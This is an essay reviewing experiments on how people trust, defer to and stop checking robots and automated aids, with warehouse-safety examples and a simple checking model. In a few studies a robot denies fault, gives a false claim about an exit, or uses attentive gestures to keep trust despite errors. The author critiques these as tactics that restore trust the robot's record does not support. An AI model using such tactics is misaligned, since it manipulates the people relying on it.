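A person who notices a conflict with the robot still has to decide who made the mistake. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video filmed from the viewpoint of someone at home with a healthcare robot. At 4 pm, the robot says it is time for their medicine, but the person remembers it being due at 5 pm. Of the 166 participants who chose one of these times, 68% chose the robot's.

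Participants then gave what they thought was the most likely reason for the mismatch. The most common answer, from 63 people, was that the user had made a mistake, for instance by misremembering the time or changing the schedule and forgetting about it. In this group, 87% followed the robot, compared with 46% of the 35 people who blamed the robot and 34% of another 35 who thought somebody else had altered its information.

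Self-blame may not have caused people to defer, since participants chose a time before they explained the mismatch, and some may have picked an explanation to suit their choice. A difference between two versions of the videos provides a better test. For half of the participants, the robot explained in detail where its information came from, including a change that someone had made from an iPad. This reduced the share who blamed the user from 50% to 22%. The share who followed the robot fell from 73% to 63%, as one would expect if self-blame leads people to defer, but a drop this small could be due to chance.

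The memory also belonged to a character in a video, and people may give up a character's memory more easily than their own. Taking an unnamed medicine an hour early may not have seemed dangerous either. Still, nearly half of those who thought the robot was at fault followed it, and self-blame can't explain why they did.

### Attentive behaviour in place of competence

People may also treat a robot's apparent interest in them as a sign of skill. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students each took turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which found useful cubes for half of the students and only one for the rest. In each group, the dog waited at a distance during some students' turns. It followed the other students closely, hopping about when they succeeded and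 lowering its head when they failed.

The students then solved nine visual puzzles, and the dog stood beside its suggested answer to each. A researcher had warned them that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. It gave wrong answers to five of the harder puzzles. Students who had searched with the poor but attentive dog chose its wrong answers about as often as those who had searched with a competent one. Students whose dog had been both poor and inattentive copied it less.

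Each group had only about 20 students, and the difference between the two poor dogs was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The questionnaires showed the same pattern much more clearly. In interviews, some students said the attentive dog made mistakes just as they did, and one trusted it because "it made me feel that I could count on it".

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, found something similar with a small robot that worked without a hidden operator and talked people through puzzles. One version offered encouragement and help when it detected frustration, while the other mostly answered questions. People trusted the encouraging version more, but their accuracy on the puzzles didn't differ reliably between the two. The study was a small pilot, and because of dropouts the team couldn't assign people to the versions entirely at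 random.

Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot arm could use leaning, gaze and cheerful gestures to keep a worker's trust even if it occasionally errs. That might help a new robot gain acceptance, but it is a poor idea for an arm whose movements signal when it is safe to reach in. If the puzzle result carries over, workers would follow wrong directions from an error-prone arm as readily as from a more reliable one.

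### Authority and rank

A robot at work also has the backing of whoever put it there. Lee and See observe that trust tends to matter less in stable organisations that run on procedures and ranks, because these already reduce uncertainty. A worker there may treat the robot's light as one more procedure and never form an opinion of its accuracy. The guests in the Hertfordshire house who described taking orders without question may have been doing something similar.

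A commanding tone probably doesn't work on everyone. Lee and See cite research in which dominant users liked software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred tentative wording. People may also defer to advanced technology in general. One student whose robot dog had been neither useful nor attentive still thought it was probably right because it was "very technological".

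Hancock and colleagues mention a bomb disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts. The rank came after the robot had performed well, so we can learn little from this case about whether rank makes people defer.

### Humanlike form and social errors

At UC Merced, a humanoid led more people into danger than a plainer robot did, but people also grow suspicious of an expressive humanoid that makes mistakes. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied this suspicion in face-to-face decisions with a humanoid called Pepper. They measured brain activity, the hormone oxytocin, self-reported trust and the robot's influence on people's choices.

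Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes sessions in which fifty men each talked with the robot Pepper, which made eye contact, nodded and gestured for half of them and stayed still for the others. The men chose an item to take to a desert island and ranked five paintings, and Pepper then argued for different choices. It behaved well in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons, and its influence on decisions fell by more than half.

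Accounts of the experiment differ on what expressiveness changed. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust declined faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, say that both versions lost trust and influence after errors, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded to the errors. With the expressive robot, two frontal brain regions involved in detecting broken expectations and judging intentions worked together more closely. This closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust and less influence. The researchers call these analyses exploratory.

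The errors came in the last round, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the drop. Topoglu and colleagues checked this with a different order of rounds and found small effects in the same direction.

For work with robots, the kind of error matters more. Pepper's errors were rude or illogical, so anyone listening could tell they were wrong, and ignoring a bad argument is good judgement. A light over the wrong bin is neither rude nor illogical, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that an expressive robot would make workers more alert to such mistakes.

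### How trust falls and comes back

People's trust in a robot can fall sharply once they notice it has made an error. Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had people on Mechanical Turk follow a robot to a meeting room in a virtual office. The robot went either straight there or through and around another room first. A fire alarm then sounded, and people had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, and a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. With no message from the robot, 71% of the people it had led directly to the meeting room followed it to the exit, compared with 24% of those it had led on the detour.

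Other participants who had seen the detour also read a message from the robot in a speech bubble. An apology or a promise to do better "next time" made no significant difference when the robot showed it on arrival at the meeting room. When the robot apologised or promised to do better "this time" during the emergency, people followed it about as often as a robot that had never taken a detour. They also followed it about as often when the message was "This exit is closer", which wasn't really true. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the words must have mattered.

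Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be a next time. They advise designers to have a robot address its mistake when it next needs someone's trust. The evidence for this is stronger for promises than for apologies. A promise made at that point worked significantly better than one made earlier, but the timing of an apology made no significant difference. The analysis of 319 people excluded those who couldn't recall the robot's message, which a busy worker might well miss.

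In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot as it succeeded, failed and apologised. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a wall and, in a separate task, counted the bricks left in storage. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

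In the delivery task, average trust on a 100-point scale fell from 76.5 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, it recovered 38%. Everyone received the apology, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of time passing or of answering the same questions again.

After the apology in the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. The students seem to have liked the robot again without fully believing it could do the job. This is reasonable, because an apology provides no evidence about competence. Naderi and colleagues also cite an earlier construction experiment in which workers who blamed themselves for a failure kept more trust in the robot than those who blamed the robot.

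The hospital game compared several kinds of message. Mangalindan and colleagues modelled trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and inferred it from players' choices. The table gives the estimated chance of each change in trust after players sent the robot alone.

| Outcome and message | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no message | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
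| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial of fault | 88% | 0% |

Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, presumably because it shifted blame away from the robot, but it did not restore trust among players who already distrusted the robot. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denial when the robot is at fault. Long explanations were the best message for restoring trust, but a single successful delivery was about twice as likely to restore it. These estimates come from only 16 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Each round also introduced a robot with a different name, so the players were probably judging the fleet as a whole.

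### Whether to repair trust when the error rate has not changed

The hospital robot failed a quarter of its deliveries on average, regardless of the messages players received. One long explanation was that a member of staff had cleaned the camera lens and the mistake wouldn't happen again. Players who believed such messages lost points. When their trust was low, players sent the robot alone on about half of the simple deliveries, which works out at an average of 21 points per delivery, but when their trust was high, they always sent it alone and averaged 12.5.

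If an error has shown people how unreliable a robot is, their lower trust is correct, and an apology that restores it leads them back into over-reliance. Hancock and colleagues describe an armed robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007 but never used in the field, because malfunctions had caused unexpected movements and soldiers didn't trust it. It would have been wrong to use a well-timed apology to gain those soldiers' trust.

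But people can also lose too much trust. Suppose the picker's robot is right 98% of the time, but after one memorable mistake the picker believes the figure is 90%. The picker will then go by the slip in every disagreement and be wrong in 49 out of 68. Here, restoring trust would prevent mistakes even though the robot hasn't improved. Robinette and colleagues' players may have overreacted in this way, since after one detour on the way to a meeting room, most of them didn't follow a robot that was pointing to a real exit.

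De Visser, one of the researchers on the Pepper experiment, says in George Mason University's account that trust "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized", and both answers follow from this principle. Repairing trust is desirable when it has fallen below what the robot's record supports, and harmful otherwise. A worker can't learn which case applies from an apology, or from a promise unless somebody has fixed the fault. The robot's error rate on the task would be more useful, if the employer has measured it.

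Messages worked best when people had to decide whether to follow the robot again. In an emergency, that is also when they have the least time to check whether a message is true. None of the players who read "This exit is closer" tried to check it.

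## How checking declines in routine work, and what training does about it

A picker who checks every direction from a reliable robot rarely finds an error. Suppose each check takes three seconds. If the robot errs once in 100 directions, the picker spends five minutes checking for every error the robot makes. The time rises to 50 minutes at one error in 1,000 directions, and to about 83 hours, or two working weeks, at one in 100,000. As the robot improves, each error takes longer to find, and the picker has fewer reminders that errors happen.

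Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* how checking less can become a self-reinforcing habit. Correct advice gradually raises people's trust in a machine, so they put less effort into checking it. While the machine is right, checking less has no bad consequences, so they check even less. A failure lowers trust more strongly than correct advice raises it, but a very reliable machine seldom fails. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on monitoring.

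### What happens after twenty minutes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the classic evidence for complacency. Forty people used a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They handled steering and fuel themselves, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

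After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine kept changing. Some of the constant routines were poor, so a predictable machine may make people complacent even if it performs badly.

When monitoring the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so the decline depended on having other work to do. An employer could assign someone only to monitor, but Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective visual attention would still apply over a full shift.

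*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency among experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if practice mostly means more hours working with a machine that is right.

People who do check are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes a low-prevalence effect, in which people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is a concern in breast-cancer screening, where only three to five cases in 1,000 involve cancer. A worker checking a reliable robot is also looking for rare errors.

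### Circuit boards that a robot had checked first

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people inspect circuit boards less well after a robot has checked them. They asked 42 students to find scratches, soldering faults and cracked capacitors in 320 images of boards. The images were blurred, and students had to move a small window over them with the mouse to see any part sharply. The task took about 90 minutes.

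Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects. The researchers had told them to find any defects the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks. Panda moved as if photographing the boards, but the researchers had prepared the marks in advance. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images but left out five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

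Students working with Panda found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet they seemed to be trying just as hard. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to 11. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups said they had put in a lot of effort, felt responsible for the task and done very well.

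Cymek and colleagues recorded mouse movements rather than eye movements, partly so that students would feel less observed. The movements show which parts of a board a student uncovered, but not how carefully the student looked. The researchers think that students who worked with the robot kept up their search routine but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

The researchers had expected to find social loafing, putting less effort into a shared task than into one's own. But the low-prevalence effect could also explain the result, because students working alone had found defects throughout the session, while students with Panda had gone through 240 images without an unmarked defect. A third group, working alone on boards with no defects until the last block, would have helped separate the two explanations.

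The statistical evidence is also modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 is consistent with a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Even if the effect is real, the robot still helped a great deal. If students kept its correct marks, each student and Panda together caught about 94 of the 96 defects, while students working alone caught about 77 (80%). Reduced attention led each student to miss roughly one more defect. That may be acceptable when inspecting cheap electronics, but the same lapse beside a moving forklift could kill someone.

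The loss may be larger in ordinary work. In Gizmodo's *Humans Are More Likely to Slack Off When Working With Robots*, Onnasch says motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. The experiment didn't test this, but its participants were students in a laboratory who knew somebody would analyse their work.

### Adding a second person

Employers might respond by having two people check the robot. If each person independently catches 70% of errors, two should catch 91%, because both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But people who know that someone else is checking may not work independently.

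In Cymek's 2024 experiments, pairs of people inspected images one after the other. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent less time searching than first inspectors, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. When second inspectors couldn't see the marks, they showed no sign of loafing, although pairs raised more false alarms than people working alone.

This suggests that a worker should form a judgement before seeing the robot's. For example, a picker could read the order slip before the light comes on, though this would slow the pick. Whether people check in turn or at the same time also matters. Cymek describes an earlier experiment with a chemical-plant task, in which two people monitoring automation at the same time did no more cross-checking in total than one person alone.

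### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues found more direct evidence that people can check something without taking in the result. Engineering students supervised a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which displayed their readings for ten seconds each.

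In the first experiment, 18 students accepted a wrong diagnosis. Seven had skipped some of the necessary checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. When the readings contradicted the aid, students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each one, while those who missed it spent their usual time.

The second experiment tested this by stopping the simulation and asking students what they had just seen. Of 88 students, 11 followed a wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of these five couldn't report the readings correctly. Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

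Trained professionals can also look without checking. Cymek and colleagues cite a study in which most pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If an employer requires workers to glance at the order slip before every pick, they may do so without actually checking it.

However, not all of the decline in checking was careless. Over time, the students in the first experiment stopped opening readings that were useful but unnecessary, while still opening more than 90% of the necessary ones, which saved effort without making their checks less conclusive. The exception was complex faults, which they could verify only by adjusting the system and watching what happened. Students whose aid also carried out the repair often skipped these adjustments. People working beside a robot may likewise stop doing the most laborious checks first.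 For example, a picker might still glance at a label but stop walking round a stack of pallets.

### When workers set the robot's pace

Workers might stay more alert if they had more control over the robot. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (2025) tested this with 40 students who assembled keyboards. Each student built five keyboards by hand and then five with a collaborative robot (cobot), which could fetch the keyboard, scan its barcode, lay out the 40 keys in order and inspect the result. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three versions of the workstation, each giving the student more control than the last.

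To test for complacency, the researchers programmed the cobot to lay out some wrong keys. Students could check the keys against the assembly instructions. They failed the test if they took at least one wrong key on two of three occasions. The table leaves out a few students and keyboards without usable data.

| What students could control | Keyboards built faster than by hand | Students who failed the wrong-key test |
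|---|---|---|
| Pausing the cobot | 16 of 75 | 9 of 15 |
| Pausing, speed and division of tasks | 28 of 64 | 7 of 11 |
| All of these and the cobot's program | 21 of 59 | 3 of 11 |

Most students who could change the cobot's speed turned it up, including 12 of the 13 who could control both speed and tasks. Those 12 then had to keep up with the cobot. The study concludes that students' choices often raised both productivity and what it calls psychological safety risks, such as losing track of the situation or failing to check the cobot. Students used their control mainly to save time rather than to make the work more sustainable.

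The gains in output were limited, since in every version fewer than half of the keyboards took less time to build than by hand. Everyone built by hand first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The figures also don't show that a faster cobot made people more complacent. About the same share of students failed when they could control the cobot's speed as when they could only pause a slower one. The study attributes the failures in the first version to the high pace students had set, and those in the second to boredom and a cobot that seemed flawless. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them.

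Students who could edit the program did best on the wrong-key test. Some had found and deleted the faulty command, so the cobot stopped offering the wrong keys. This prevented the error, which is different from noticing a wrong key on the table. Studying the program may also have taught students what could go wrong. However, two students who changed the program without help made the cobot less predictable, and six made no changes because they felt short of time.

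### Slow to ask for help

Even a worker who notices that something is wrong may not act immediately. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 20 people built a 32-piece puzzle with a robot arm that fetched some of the pieces. The researchers hid the 23rd piece in a cardboard box and showed the assembly instructions on a tablet in greyscale to make them harder to follow. Anyone who was stuck could say "need help" to reach a person outside the room.

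People showed signs of needing help during 28% of the task. After realising they needed it, they took 2.1 minutes on average to ask. Four took more than three minutes, and two never asked. Two people finished the model without the missing piece even though they had noticed it was gone.

The 28% figure probably overstates how often people were in trouble. For more than two thirds of that time, they showed only mild signs, such as pausing or looking back and forth, which are normal when working out a puzzle. The delay before asking for help is better evidence that people were reluctant to ask, and some said in interviews that they worried about bothering the helper or being judged.

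Eleven participants were open to getting help from a robot, compared with six who were open to getting it from a human. But they were only imagining the robot's help, and a robot would be a poor second opinion on its own directions. The missing piece also put nobody at risk. People might call for help sooner if they thought a robot was about to injure someone, but a picker who suspects that a bin is wrong could easily keep working for two minutes.

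### Training with failures

The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people do better after seeing the machine fail. They trained 24 engineering students on a version of the life-support simulation and warned them all that the aid might fail. For half of the students, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers told these students afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

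In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the warned students had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training.

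The training therefore helped mainly by preparing students for the first failure. This is valuable in work with robots, where the first missed warning could injure somebody. But the groups had only about ten people each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The training didn't reduce the other kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave students false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

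People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable and keep trusting the rest, as Lee and See's idea of functional specificity would predict. That is reasonable if nobody has shown them the other functions failing. But a picker who has seen the robot light up the wrong bin may check bins more carefully and still assume that no forklift is coming when there is no warning tone. Training would have to include both wrong bin lights and missing warning tones, and probably also an arm that starts moving after it has seemed to stop.

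### How long the effect lasts

In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't seen it fail.

Sessions lasted half an hour or two hours. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the aid fail early opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and this difference lasted to the end. The first group's trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. This suggests that training can make people check more without leaving them with a lasting distrust of the machine.

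Students who had never seen the aid fail showed no sign of becoming more complacent after a longer run of correct advice, which doesn't fit the idea that checking steadily gets worse during such a run. When the wrong diagnosis came after five correct ones, 6 of 22 students followed it, compared with 3 of 22 when it came after twenty. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Two hours is still very short compared with a job. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work these effects usually develop over months and years. An employer can't tell from their results whether a picker who saw the robot fail in January will still be checking in June.

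Research with physical robots offers little evidence on this point. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* (Hopko, Wang and Mehta, 2022) reviewed 61 papers published up to 2020 and found that people who trust a cobot more tend to supervise it less, as in the screen experiments. But only 18 of the papers described participants' training, and a typical study had about 21 people.

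If the effect of training does fade, repeating the failures might restore it. Cymek describes a similar practice in airport security, where X-ray machines insert fake threats into baggage images so that screeners don't get used to finding nothing. In the 1993 experiment, people whose automated routine kept changing noticed more of its failures, which suggests that variation also helps.

A warehouse could occasionally have its robot light up the wrong bin, if a scan at the packing station would catch any wrong item. It should never plant a false signal that an aisle is clear or that an arm is safe to reach under. Workers could practise for those failures in virtual reality, or with the machine's power disconnected. Too many planted errors would make a good robot seem unreliable and could lead workers to ignore it. But occasional ones would show whether a worker still notices mistakes, which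 an employer can't learn from how long the worker spends looking.

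## The time needed to check a direction and the time available

A worker who checks every direction can still fail to stop in time. Suppose the worker at the mouth of the aisle is walking at 1.4 metres a second and is 3.5 metres from the path of the reversing forklift when the lamp turns green. Stopping takes one step of about 0.7 metres, so the worker has to begin that step within 2.8 metres, or two seconds. Noticing the lamp takes 0.4 seconds, leaning forward and looking left takes 1.0, judging whether the forklift is moving takes 0.5, and beginning to stop takes 0.3. The total is 2.2 seconds, which is 0.2 seconds too long, so the worker walks into the forklift's path despite doing the check correctly.

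In this invented example, checking a direction takes 2.2 seconds, the total time needed to notice, look, judge and act. The time available is two seconds, and it ends when the collision becomes unavoidable, which is before the collision happens.

The time available to check a robot's direction varies much more than the time the check takes. A picker who takes an item from the wrong bin can put it back until the parcel leaves the building, perhaps an hour later, so there is plenty of time for a three-second check. Someone who reaches under an arm that is about to move may have only a fraction of a second, and the same check would take too long to prevent an injury.

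Each stage can also take longer than it should. People notice some faults sooner than others. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites research in which people reacted faster to more severe robot failures, but an ordinary green lamp gives no sign of any failure. People can look faster, but they then miss more, which *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes as a consistent finding across many kinds of search task. Judging takes longer when someone has to guess where a forklift will be in three seconds than when they only have to compare two bin numbers. Acting takes longer for someone carrying a carton.

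### A model of the check

A simple model gives the chance that a worker catches a wrong direction as

chance of catching it = a × q × d

where a is the chance that the worker tries to check, q is the chance that the check finishes in time, and d is the chance that a finished check reveals the error.

In an invented example, a robot gives a worker 400 directions a shift, and one in 2,000 is wrong. The worker then receives a wrong direction every five shifts on average. If the worker tries to check half of the directions, half of those checks finish in time, and a finished check reveals 90% of errors, the chance of catching a wrong direction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 22.5%. The worker will then act on a wrong direction about every 6.5 shifts, which is not much better than every five shifts with no checking.

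| Tries to check (a) | Finishes in time (q) | Reveals the error (d) | Share of errors the worker catches | Shifts between wrong directions acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 22.5% | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 44% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 40.5% | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 79% | 24 |

Giving the worker enough time for nearly every check lengthens the interval from 6.5 shifts to about 9. Unlimited time would add little more, because the worker doesn't try to check half of the wrong directions. Persuading the worker to check more often, without allowing more time, helps about as little. Making both changes lengthens the interval to about 24 shifts, much more than the sum of their separate effects.

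Slowing a robot down does little for workers who have stopped checking its directions. Vigilance training is meant to keep workers checking, but it does little if they don't have time to check.

### Whether a and q are independent

The table treats a and q as if an employer could change one without changing the other. In practice, workers may decide whether to check partly based on how much time they have.

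Suppose half of a robot's directions leave enough time for a check. One worker cannot tell which ones do and tries to check half of each kind, which gives the first row of the table. Another worker can tell, and tries to check 90% of the directions that leave enough time and 10% of those that don't. This second worker also tries to check half of all directions, but 90% of the attempts finish in time, so the catch rate is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5%.

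If every direction left enough time for a check, the second worker would try to check 90% of them, and the interval between wrong directions acted on would rise from 8.4 shifts to about 26. If the worker still tried to check only half of them (a = 0.5), unlimited time would lengthen the interval only to 9.1 shifts. An employer who timed this worker's checks might conclude that more time was pointless, because nearly all of the checks already finish.

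Slowing the robot down may not lead workers to check its directions more often. A worker who skips checks out of habit won't start again just because there is more time, and a manager may use the extra seconds to raise the quota. Experiments are needed to show which of these happens.

### Reliance under time pressure

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the rest of the time. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on these puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle. The others saw no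 timers.

People who saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle spent 41 seconds on each puzzle if they had a timer and 76 seconds if they didn't. When the AI's recommendation was wrong or second-best, those with timers gave the same answer as the AI in 59% of cases, compared with 41% for those without.

Both groups had the same 20 minutes, and the only thing that happened when the 60-second timer ran out was that its numbers turned red. On average, people with timers finished well before the 60 seconds were up. Most of the extra errors therefore probably came from people who checked less, or less carefully, because they felt hurried, rather than from checks that ran out of time. If so, time pressure lowered a and d even where q was not the limit.

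With timers on the screen, people who had the advice still scored higher than people who didn't, at 0.74 out of 1 compared with 0.51. Some of the recommendations people wrongly accepted were only second-best, so the 59% overstates how often they made a serious mistake.

Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment gave a less clear result. Each of 159 people switched between working with and without timers every five minutes, and over-reliance was only slightly higher with timers (56%) than without (51%), a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had started without timers kept working quickly after their first timed block, even when the timers were gone. If workers do the same, those who stop checking directions during the morning rush won't start again in a quiet afternoon, although the experiment was far too short to show how long such a habit lasts.

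Earlier findings on whether hurried people rely more on machines are mixed, according to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026). In *Stuck on Suggestions*, they cite research in which people relied less on automation when time was short. The difference may depend partly on whether people answer before they see the machine's recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues describe research in which people first answered alone, then saw the AI's recommendation, and usually relied on it less when they had less time to revise their answers. People in a hurry may keep whichever answer they already have, their own or the machine's. In Swaroop and colleagues' own experiments, however, people who answered first went along with poor recommendations slightly more often when they had timers, so this explanation is incomplete.

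If it is even partly right, it matters for the picker, because the light gives them the machine's answer before they have read the slip.

### Experts, and machines better than their users

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 trained pathology experts, who resemble skilled workers more closely than people recruited online do. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. They judged half the images under a time limit. In about 7% of cases, a wrong estimate from the AI led an expert to abandon an earlier correct one.

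Time pressure did not make the experts' errors more common, but it made the experts rely more on the AI's figures and made their errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Time pressure could make errors larger without making them more common because an estimate on a scale can be wrong by a little or a lot, whereas a picker choosing between two bins is either right or wrong.

Relying on a machine is also the better choice when the machine performs better than the person. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that hurried participants in a simulated drone mission depended more on an automated aid for detecting targets. Overall performance rose when the aid was highly reliable and fell when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes a related experiment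 by Rice and Keller. People with plenty of time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried people followed it and did at least as well as the aid. Tunstall and Rice then found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

A picker comparing two printed numbers usually has an easy task, so time pressure is unlikely to help much. Time pressure also makes people defer to the machine without helping them judge whether they should, so they accept a reliable robot's rare errors along with its correct directions.

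### What people skip when they hurry

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) recorded how much people searched before they decided. Participants used a mouse to uncover parts of a simulated medical image and look for target letters. They searched less both when time was short and when a highly reliable aid advised them. Time pressure made them less accurate when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. However, person and aid together did worse than the aid alone at every level of time pressure, which is less encouraging than Rice and Keller's result.

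In a similar experiment on airport luggage, 45 novices had either five or ten seconds to find a gun or knife in each X-ray image (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*). People with five seconds detected fewer threats. When a bag contained no threat, they uncovered less of it before deciding. An aid that was right 85% of the time made performance worse overall, because it was no better than the people using it.

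If the time ran out, the researchers counted the bag as safe. People who work beside a robot likewise often accept its directions because they run out of time to check them. For example, a worker who walks into the aisle while still looking for the forklift has, in effect, accepted the green lamp's signal.

More information does not necessarily make up for less time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Showing people more about the reasons for the advice improved their accuracy overall, but they were still less accurate with 12 seconds than with 25.

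One experiment with military personnel found no such loss, but it was poorly suited to detecting one. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack. They found no effect of time pressure on how often participants attacked, but they did not report how often participants followed wrong advice, which could rise while the number of attacks stayed the same. Participants felt slightly less responsible for decisions they made in 4 seconds (70.8 against 73.3, on a scale from −100 to 100). The drop is statistically significant but too small to matter much by itself.

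These studies all used screen tasks in which nobody could get hurt. They support the claim that people who feel hurried check less and, when the machine's answer comes first, often follow it more. They don't show how large the effect would be in a warehouse, where workers may have to turn round to check and a mistake may injure someone.

### The robot's own speed

How quickly a robot acts can also affect how people judge its directions. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023) varied how long people waited for a task partner to act, from 1 to 20 seconds. Longer waits lowered both trust in the partner and reliance on it. The result was the same online and face to face with a robot, and the analysis suggested that reliance fell because trust did.

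In the three studies in *Hard to resist quicker decisions* (2026), people conformed more to a group's decision when the other members answered quickly. Fast answers from humans had more influence than fast answers from robots, because people took a human's speed as a stronger sign of confidence.

A fast robot may therefore cause over-reliance both by leaving less time for a check and by making a check seem less necessary. A pause could reduce both effects, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular direction is right, so workers may rely too little on a slower robot's correct directions. They may also use the pause to do something else.

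Time pressure is one of several demands on a worker's attention. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), people built pyramids with a robot and trusted it more when the task was mentally demanding. This suggests that a busy worker may be more willing to rely on the robot instead of thinking the task through, though the result concerns trust rather than whether people follow wrong directions.

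### How long drivers need to take over

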